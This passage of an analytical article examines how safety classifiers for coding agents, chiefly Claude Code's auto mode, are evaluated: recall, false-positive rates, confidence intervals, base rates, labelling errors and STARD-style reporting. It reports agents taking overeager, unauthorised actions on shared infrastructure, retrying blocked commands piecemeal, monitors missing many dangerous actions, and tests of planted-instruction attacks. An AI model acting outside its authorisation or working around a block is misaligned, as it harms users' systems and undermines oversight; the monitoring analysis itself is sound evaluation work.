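Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which the agent happened to overstep, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable and that the difference doesn't reveal a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, so it lacks some of the information these tasks require, such as a list of jobs and their owners. Anthropic acknowledges that when the user hasn't named a job, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent found from one the agent made up.

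Some of the false positives may be policy disagreements about what the user has authorised. Anthropic tells the classifier that a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting many at once, and that "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. In Ji's vaguest prompts, the user says only that a job "could use attention", and the fixed rule still treats cancelling it as authorised. A classifier that followed Anthropic's instructions might block the cancellation, which the test would count as a false positive.

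The results for high-risk targets, such as production services, fit this explanation. Auto mode blocked 34.8% of harmless actions on them, compared with 9.2% on low-risk targets. Its recall was only 25% on high-risk targets, up from 12% on low-risk ones. Anthropic's rules specifically mention changes to shared infrastructure, so the stricter standard there is partly deliberate. However, it didn't help the classifier recognise which targets the user meant.

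Ji's rates are probably more relevant to a team whose agents manage jobs on a shared cluster than to one that mainly writes code. But both sets of rates predate the current classifier, which has new rules, including one against cluster commands that affect more than the resource the user named.

### Chance in a small test

Even on identical work, a second set of 52 overeager actions would probably produce a different false-negative rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. The Wilson interval includes every true rate *t* for which the measured rate *m*, from *n* cases, would be within 1.96 standard errors:

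|*m* − *t*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*t*(1 − *t*) / *n*)

If the 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses out of 52, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. If the 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 40 wrong blocks out of 10,000, its interval runs from 0.29% to 0.54%.

In the running example, which assumes a base rate of 0.1%, the full pipeline might therefore miss 9 to 30 of the 100 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 290 to 540 harmless ones. Precision would be 24% at the best ends of both intervals and 11% at the worst ends.

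*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a test of coding agents on 45 hard tasks, reports Wilson intervals with its scores. The interval for an agent setup that passed 34 of the 45 tasks is 61.3% to 85.8%. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, gives counts for its smallest samples because percentages would suggest more precision than the data support. Its grader had 1 false reject in 6 and 2 false accepts in 8.

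The Wilson interval assumes that cases are independent. The actions in Ji's test weren't, because an agent may attempt several similar actions in one session. For instance, when auto mode blocked a restart command, the agent often retried the services one at a time, which added more false positives. Ji and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap. They drew a new set of prompts at random from the original ones 10,000 times, each time keeping all the actions belonging to each prompt and recalculating the rate. This gave a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the false-negative rate, barely wider than the Wilson interval of 73.7% to 86.6% for 115 of 142.

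Neither interval accounts for the choice of tasks. Without the storage tasks, auto mode would have missed 37 of 58 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 64%, which is far below the bottom of both intervals. A confidence interval shows how much the result might vary if researchers drew more cases of the same kinds, but not how much it would change with different kinds.

Intervals are also easy to misread. Auto mode missed 94.4% of dangerous actions (interval 83.3% to 100%) when the prompt named one target and 77.6% (65.6% to 88.9%) when it used the broadest wording. The two intervals overlap between 83.3% and 88.9%, although Ji and colleagues write that they don't. Ji and colleagues do caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the trend.

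### How many dangerous actions a test needs

To estimate a recall near 83% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

1.96² × 0.83 × 0.17 / 0.05² ≈ 217 dangerous actions

That is four times as many as Anthropic had. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 2.5 points would take a sample of about 870.

At the assumed base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to draw about 217,000 actions at random to find 217 dangerous ones. Labelling them at one minute each would take about 3,600 hours. According to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), random sampling gives the right answer on average, but any one estimate can be far off when errors are rare.

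The false-positive rate is much easier to measure because almost every action in a random sample is harmless. Anthropic could therefore estimate it to within about 0.13 percentage points from 10,000 tool calls.

A team can save labour by sampling blocked and allowed actions separately. In the running example, it could label all 483 blocked actions and find the 83 true positives. It would then label a random sample of the 99,517 allowed actions and scale up the number of misses:

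estimated misses = dangerous actions found × 99,517 / allowed actions labelled

Only 17 of the allowed actions are dangerous, about one in 5,850. A team that labelled 1,000 allowed actions at random would have an 84% chance of finding no dangerous ones, and it would then estimate recall at 100%. If it found one, that action would represent about 100 misses, and the estimate would drop to 45%. The true recall is 83%, and a sample of this size can't produce an estimate close to that.

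*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimated what share of rule violations an automated scanner caught. The researchers tried to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, so their intervals for recall were wide.

Sampling works better when a team can tell which allowed actions were close to being blocked. Auto mode's two stages give a rough indication. In the running example, about one in 780 of the actions the second stage releases is dangerous, compared with one in 13,850 of those the filter allows. Labelling the released actions would find misses about 18 times as fast, but the team would still have to sample the actions the filter allows to estimate the misses among them.

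*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a finer version of this method for a model that looks for pregnancies in police crash reports. The study sampled only 25 reports to which the model gave a probability below 0.30 and 100 to which it gave a probability above 0.95. It sampled the uncertain reports in between much more heavily, then weighted each report by 1 divided by its chance of selection to restore the original mix.

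Without such weights, some measures are meaningless. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) omits accuracy for a deliberately uneven sample, because accuracy would mostly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. If a team labelled the 483 blocked actions in the running example and 483 of the allowed ones, the pipeline's accuracy in that sample would be about 59%, compared with 99.58% in the full set. Its precision would still be 17%, because precision is calculated only from the blocked actions.

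### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

A test that finds no errors also needs an upper limit. In Trajectory Labs' evaluation of planted instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. If the true success rate were *t* and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts would be (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives approximately

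*t* = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 attempts, the upper limit is 3 / 720, or about 0.4%.

But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A model that resists a planted instruction once will probably resist the same instruction again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If all ten attempts at a scenario always had the same result, the test would have only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 3 / 72, or about 4%.

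The truth is probably somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is

720 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 effective attempts and an upper limit of 2.3%. Testing a new set of scenarios would lower the limit far more than running the old ones another ten times.

The zero success rate with auto mode is also weak evidence that it helped, because Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about 52% of the time even if auto mode had no effect. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, all 2,160 would fail about 14% of the time.

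A perfect score is even weaker evidence when there are fewer cases. *Counting the Uncounted* found no false positives among 27 negative cases, a specificity of 100%, but warns that 27 cases only loosely limit the false-positive rate. By the rule of three, that rate could still be as high as 11%. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that 20 repeats could show only that one model's verdict flipped less than about 16% of the time.

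### Wrong labels

More data won't correct an error in the labels. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless actions in the running example as dangerous. This adds about 500 mislabelled actions to the 100 dangerous ones. The full pipeline blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and, at its usual false-positive rate, about 2 of the mislabelled ones. Its measured recall would be about 85 out of 600, or 14%, although its true recall is 83%.

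The opposite mistake, labelling dangerous actions as harmless, changes the measured rates much less. If labellers did this to 10 of the 100 dangerous actions, measured recall would still be about 83%, provided those 10 were as easy to detect as the other 90. The measured false-positive rate would rise only from 0.400% to 0.408%.

These calculations assume that the labellers and the check make unrelated mistakes. If similar models did the labelling and the checking, the 500 mislabelled actions might include all 400 that the pipeline wrongly blocks. Measured recall would then be about 80%, close to the true figure, but the false-positive rate would appear to be zero because every unnecessary block would be counted as correct.

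Ji and colleagues compared a sample of Claude Opus's labels with a person's, and the two agreed on 44 of 50 actions. Reversing the six disputed labels lowered the false-negative rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. This test underestimates how much labeling errors could change the rate, because about 30 of the 253 labels would be disputed if the same rate of disagreement held for all of them.

All six disputes concerned file edits, which auto mode always allows, so changing those labels can only turn misses into correct decisions or the reverse. If all 30 labels changed in the same direction, the false-negative rate would be between about 76% and 84%. More than half of the actions in Ji's test were dangerous, so a few wrong labels can't outnumber the truly dangerous actions as they do in the running example.

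A defect in the grader can be much more serious. *RoboBugBench* traced its initial false-reject rate of 43.8% to the grader. Another of its criteria, meant to check that a robot was working, accepted one that never moved.

Labeling all ordinary traffic as harmless can also raise the measured false-positive rate, because every block then counts as a mistake. At the assumed base rate, 10,000 actions would include 10 dangerous ones. The pipeline would correctly block about 8 of them, but those blocks would count as false positives.

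Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of its 10,000 real tool calls were harmless. If it counted every block as wrong, but 8 of the about 40 blocks were right, the actual false-positive rate would be about 0.32% instead of 0.4%. Precision in the running example would be about 21% instead of 17%.

### Estimating the base rate

A team that doesn't know its base rate might try to work it out from the share of actions that its check blocks. That share combines correct and wrong blocks:

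share blocked = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for the base rate gives

*p* = (share blocked − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. In the running example it gives (0.483% − 0.4%) / (83% − 0.4%), or 0.1%, which is the base rate assumed at the start.

The calculated base rate is much less reliable when it relies on measured error rates. If the true false-positive rate were 0.29%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the same share of blocks would imply a base rate of about 0.23%. If it were 0.54%, the top of the interval, the calculated base rate would be negative. Dangerous actions cause so few of the blocks that a small error in the false-positive rate can hide them completely. Even a test on about 96,000 harmless actions, which would measure the false-positive rate to within 0.04 percentage points, would only narrow the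 base rate to between 0.05% and 0.15%.

The formula is more useful for finding a maximum base rate. If Anthropic's 0.4% counts every block in its real traffic, those 10,000 calls had about 40 blocks. Even if all 40 were correct, a recall of 83% would mean only about 48 dangerous actions, a base rate of 0.48%, which is well above the assumed 0.1%. But if Anthropic removed dangerous calls before calculating the rate, the published figure can't be used to calculate a maximum.

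The same correction applies when a model grades the test cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It overestimates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%. A grader with these error rates would report something present in 1% of cases as present in about 31%.

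Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's two error rates from a smaller set that people have also labelled, then put those rates into Rogan and Gladen's formula. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both sets. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled cases to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but an interval of about that width would be far too wide for a base rate near 0.1%. They also recommend labelling more cases from the class whose error rate adds more uncertainty. For a rare class, that usually means labelling mostly negative cases.

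The correction can make the estimate worse if the labelled set is too small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can become unstable, often most severely when the grader is weak. This happens because the formula divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which magnifies every error in the numerator when the two rates are close together.

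### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has several of these problems. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm. If they also flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of those would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be much safer. If they flagged 3,000, then 72 of those would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto mode would be worse whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

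Auto mode sessions could well be flagged at a different rate from other sessions. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more chances to be flagged. A session might also be flagged for an attempt that the classifier blocked. Such sessions would add to the number flagged without adding any harm, so the percentage of flagged auto mode sessions that involved harm would fall.

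The model that graded the harm may also have made mistakes. Suppose it detected 80% of the sessions with serious unrequested harm and wrongly reported such harm in 2% of the others. Correcting for those errors would lower the manual rate from 6.3% to about 5.5% and the auto mode rate from 2.4% to about 0.5%. The manual rate would then be about 11 times the auto mode rate instead of 2.6 times, so grading errors can hide much of a real difference even when the error rates are the same in both groups.

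Unequal grading errors could exaggerate the difference instead. In a manual session, the user may have clicked "approve" on the harmful command itself, and the grader had to decide whether that click counted as asking for the command. A grader that usually didn't count it would make manual approval look worse than one that usually did.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* also warns that model graders can favour work that resembles their own. This bias is less likely to explain Anthropic's result, because Claude did the work in both groups.

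The role of chance is harder to assess because Anthropic published the percentages without the numbers of sessions. If the 2.4% came from 3 of 125 sessions, its 95% confidence interval would be 0.8% to 6.8%, which includes the manual rate. If it came from 30 of 1,250, the interval would be 1.7% to 3.4%.

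## Why the rates have to be reported together

Readers can allow for chance, wrong labels or an unusual mix of test actions only if an evaluation reports enough numbers. They need at least three measures to fill in the whole two-by-two table as percentages, and three can be enough if none of them can be calculated from the others. Readers can then use the raw counts to judge how much those percentages could be due to chance.

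### Three unknowns

Dividing each cell of the table by the number of checked actions gives four shares that add up to 100%. Any three of them determine the fourth, so the table has three free quantities. These are the shares for the full pipeline in the running example, with its assumed base rate of 0.1%.

| | Dangerous action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocks** | 0.083% | 0.400% |
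| **Check allows** | 0.017% | 99.500% |

Each measure fixes one relation among these shares. A recall of 83% means that there are 83 true positives for every 17 false negatives, however the harmless actions are classified. A precision of 17% means that there are 17 true positives for every 83 false positives. Accuracy fixes only the sum of the true positives and true negatives. Since three quantities are free, reporting one measure leaves two of them undetermined, and reporting two measures leaves one.

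The base rate, recall and the false-positive rate are enough together. The base rate divides the actions between the two columns, recall splits the dangerous column, and the false-positive rate splits the harmless one:

TP share = *p* × recall

FN share = *p* × (1 − recall)

FP share = (1 − *p*) × FPR

TN share = (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

Precision can take the place of the base rate, because rearranging Bayes' rule in its odds form gives

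odds of *p* = odds of precision × FPR / recall

For the pipeline this is (83 / 400) × (0.004 / 0.83), or about 0.001, which is the assumed base rate of 0.1%. A developer who publishes precision, recall and the false-positive rate for the same set of actions has therefore published the base rate too. (The formula fails if the check blocked no harmless actions, because precision is then 100% at any base rate.)

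A report could also give accuracy instead of the base rate, but rounding makes accuracy a poor substitute. A base rate calculated from precision rounded to 17% is between 0.095% and 0.102%, while one calculated from accuracy rounded to 99.6% could be anything from zero to 0.3%.

A long list of measures may contain very little information. A developer could report that the pipeline has a recall of 83%, a false-negative rate of 17%, a specificity of 99.6%, a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a balanced accuracy of 91.3% and a Peirce score of 82.6%. All six can be calculated from recall and the false-positive rate, so the base rate is still unknown. Similarly, only two of precision, recall and F1 are independent, because F1 is calculated from the other two. *ToolSafe* reports a better set: accuracy, recall and F1. Readers can calculate precision from recall and F1, and then use accuracy to find the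 base rate.

### Different checks with the same score

The next table compares the pipeline with invented checks, each of which matches it on one measure. All of them screen the running example's 100 dangerous and 99,900 harmless actions.

| Check | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 83 | about 400 |
| Same accuracy (99.58%) | 0 | 317 |
| Same precision (17%) | 8 | 39 |
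| Same recall (83%) | 83 | 9,990 |
| Same false-positive rate (0.4%) | 0 | about 400 |

The check with the same accuracy is worse than no check, since it catches no dangerous actions and blocks 317 harmless ones. The check with the same precision has a recall of only 8%, so 92 dangerous actions get through. Its accuracy is 99.87%, higher than the pipeline's, because it blocks so few actions. A developer who compared only precision and accuracy would therefore rate this check above the pipeline.

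Recall and the false-positive rate together would be enough to tell all five checks apart, but only because the checks are run on the same actions. When the base rate can vary, any two of precision, recall and the false-positive rate can be the same in very different situations.

| Published figures | Running example | Another situation with the same figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 83%, FPR 0.4% | base rate 0.1%, precision 17% | base rate 0.01%, precision 2% |
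| Precision 17%, recall 83% | base rate 0.1%, FPR 0.4% | base rate 1%, FPR 4% |
| Precision 17%, FPR 0.4% | base rate 0.1%, recall 83% | base rate 1%, recall 8.3% |

A user would notice these differences. At a false-positive rate of 4%, a session with 200 harmless actions would have eight wrong blocks on average, instead of fewer than one. With a recall of 8.3% and a base rate of 1%, 917 dangerous actions would get through for every 100,000 actions checked, compared with 17 in the running example.

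### Why the counts matter too

Percentages give the proportions of the table but not its size, so readers need the counts to calculate confidence intervals.

Counts also let readers catch mistakes. Ji and colleagues give a wrong-block rate of 29.5% for restarting services. The correct figure is 32.5%, which readers can work out only because the paper prints all four confusion-matrix counts for each kind of task. Anthropic printed only percentages and test-set sizes, so nobody outside the company can tell how many misses produced the fast filter's puzzling 6.6%.

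### Leading with one number

A reasonable objection to reporting the rates together is that most readers want one number and will skip a table of six. An announcement has room for one headline number, and if the developer doesn't choose it, whoever writes the news story will.

A report can lead with one measure if it also gives the other figures and the condition under which that measure was taken. Both rates fit in a short sentence, such as "Blocks 83% of dangerous actions while blocking 0.4% of harmless ones." If only the first rate were reported, the developer could make the result look better by switching to the filter alone, which has a recall of 93% but blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. The condition includes the kind of dangerous action, since the same pipeline caught 94% of the synthetic exfiltration attempts.

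The measure that should come first depends on the reader's decision. A team about to give an agent access to a live database will look for recall first. Someone choosing a tool for routine coding may care more about interruptions from false alarms. A weighted sum of all errors would give both readers a single number, but each would need a different weight for a missed dangerous action.

### What five evaluations published

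The next table lists what five evaluations of checks on coding agents reported. "Calculable" means readers can work out the figure from other figures in the same publication.

| Evaluation | FPR | Recall or FNR | Base rate | Precision | Counts | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | yes | yes | no | no | test-set sizes | no |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | approval rates only | yes | no | no | no | no |
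| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | yes | yes | calculable (56%) | calculable (55%) | all four cells | yes |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | no | yes | no | no | dangerous commands only | no |
| *Shall We Approve?*, October 2026 | yes | yes | 50% by design | calculable (99%) | test-set sizes | for the FPR, not for recall |

Only the two academic papers report enough data to fill in a two-by-two table. Both used test sets in which about half the cases were dangerous, so neither base rate matches that of ordinary work.

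Auto mode's precision was 55% in the test by Ji and colleagues, where 56% of all actions were dangerous. An action it blocked was therefore slightly less likely to be dangerous than one picked at random, even though its precision was far higher than the 17% in the running example.

The companies' evaluations leave out base rates, which is understandable because finding rare dangerous actions in real traffic takes an enormous amount of labelling. They also leave out counts, which is harder to excuse because the developer already has them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but they don't say how many actions it was tested on. The 95% confidence interval would be 75% to 97% if the reviewer denied 28 of 31 actions, but 88% to 92% if it denied 903 of 1,000.

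Anthropic did publish counts for its experiment with paid testers, so readers can calculate the intervals. If we treat the commands as independent, the intervals are 87% to 91% for auto mode and 12% to 16% for the testers. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, though the experiment may have other problems.

Precision also depends on whether an evaluation counts tasks or commands. Caper's 99% precision in *Shall We Approve?* is a share of the 87 tasks in which it blocked the command that ran the script. But Caper judged 1,316 commands across the benchmark and blocked 12.8% of them, or about 168. Some of the other 80 or so blocks may have been repeated attempts to run the same script, but in about 20 tasks Caper blocked only other commands. The paper doesn't label those commands as dangerous or harmless, so readers can't work out the precision per command, which is what a user would experience.

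### The standard for medical tests

Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it and lists 30 items that every such study should report. Several apply directly to checks on AI agents.

| What STARD asks for | Equivalent for a check on an agent |
|---|---|
| Test results tabulated against the reference standard | the four counts |
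| Estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% intervals | intervals for recall and the false-positive rate |
| Setting, location and dates | whose agents, on what work, with which version of the check |
| The reference standard, in enough detail to replicate it | who or what labelled the actions, and by which rule |
| Cut-offs, and whether the researchers set them in advance | the threshold or instructions, and whether the developer tuned them on the test set |
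| A diagram of the flow of participants | how many actions skipped the check or dropped out of the test |
| Intended use and role of the test | whether the check replaces the user's approval or adds to it |

("Precision" in the second row has its everyday meaning of exactness, not the share of blocked actions that are dangerous.)

STARD has no separate item for the base rate, because the tabulated results contain it. Whether that base rate is meaningful depends on how the researchers found their cases, which is also a STARD reporting item.

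A test's error rates vary between settings because the mix of patients varies, which is called the spectrum effect. Bossuyt and colleagues add that the rates also depend on which tests the patients have already had. Similarly, a check on an agent faces harder cases when simple rules have already approved the easiest actions.

Under STARD, a study should also report whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test's result. Someone who knows that a check blocked an action may be more likely to call the action dangerous, which would make the check look better than it is. Ji and colleagues gave their labelling model the full conversation, which would normally include auto mode's refusals, so the model's input probably revealed the verdicts. The fixed list of authorised targets left little room for the verdicts to affect its labels.

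Studies still omit many of the items that the reporting standard asks for. Evaluations of the 2003 version of STARD found that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after it appeared. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of point-of-care ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, a review of 114 studies from the journal *European Radiology*, fewer than 20% of the studies printed the table of test results against the reference standard, the one item from which readers could have calculated all the basic measures.

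Medical journals can require the checklist before they publish a study. A company that announces a check on its own website has no such editor, so pressure to report the rates together would have to come from customers or outside evaluators.

### A short report for the running example

A useful report doesn't need all 30 items. The one below covers auto mode's full pipeline at launch and fits in a small table.

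| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check | Claude Code auto mode, both stages, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 |
| Intended use | replaces routine approval by the user, but not careful review of high-stakes infrastructure |
| Dangerous test actions | 52 real overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later |
| Harmless test actions | 10,000 tool calls from employees' everyday work; labelling method not published |
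| Recall | 43 of 52, or 83% (95% interval 70% to 91%) |
| False-positive rate | about 40 of 10,000, or 0.4% (0.29% to 0.54%) |
| Base rate | not published; **assumed** to be 0.1% |
| Expected in 100,000 actions, at the assumed base rate | blocks 83 of 100 dangerous actions and about 400 of 99,900 harmless ones |
| Precision, at the assumed base rate | 17% (11% to 24%, using the ends of both intervals above) |
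| Precision at other assumed base rates | 2% at 0.01%, 68% at 1% |
| Actions not checked | file reads, searches, edits inside the project and anything a narrow user rule allows |
| Known weakness of the test | Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions |

The counts in the recall and false-positive rows come from rounded percentages. The recall count of 43 must be right, because 9 is the only number of misses out of 52 that rounds to 17%. The false-positive count of 40 could be anything from 35 to 44, and Anthropic could replace it with the exact figure.

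The report separates what Anthropic measured from what depends on the assumed base rate. A team that doesn't know its own base rate can still see that its precision might be anywhere from 2% to 68%, and that it shouldn't plan around the 17% figure.

The report leaves out severity, which is also on the STARD checklist, because Anthropic hasn't said how much damage the 52 actions, or the nine missed ones, would have done.
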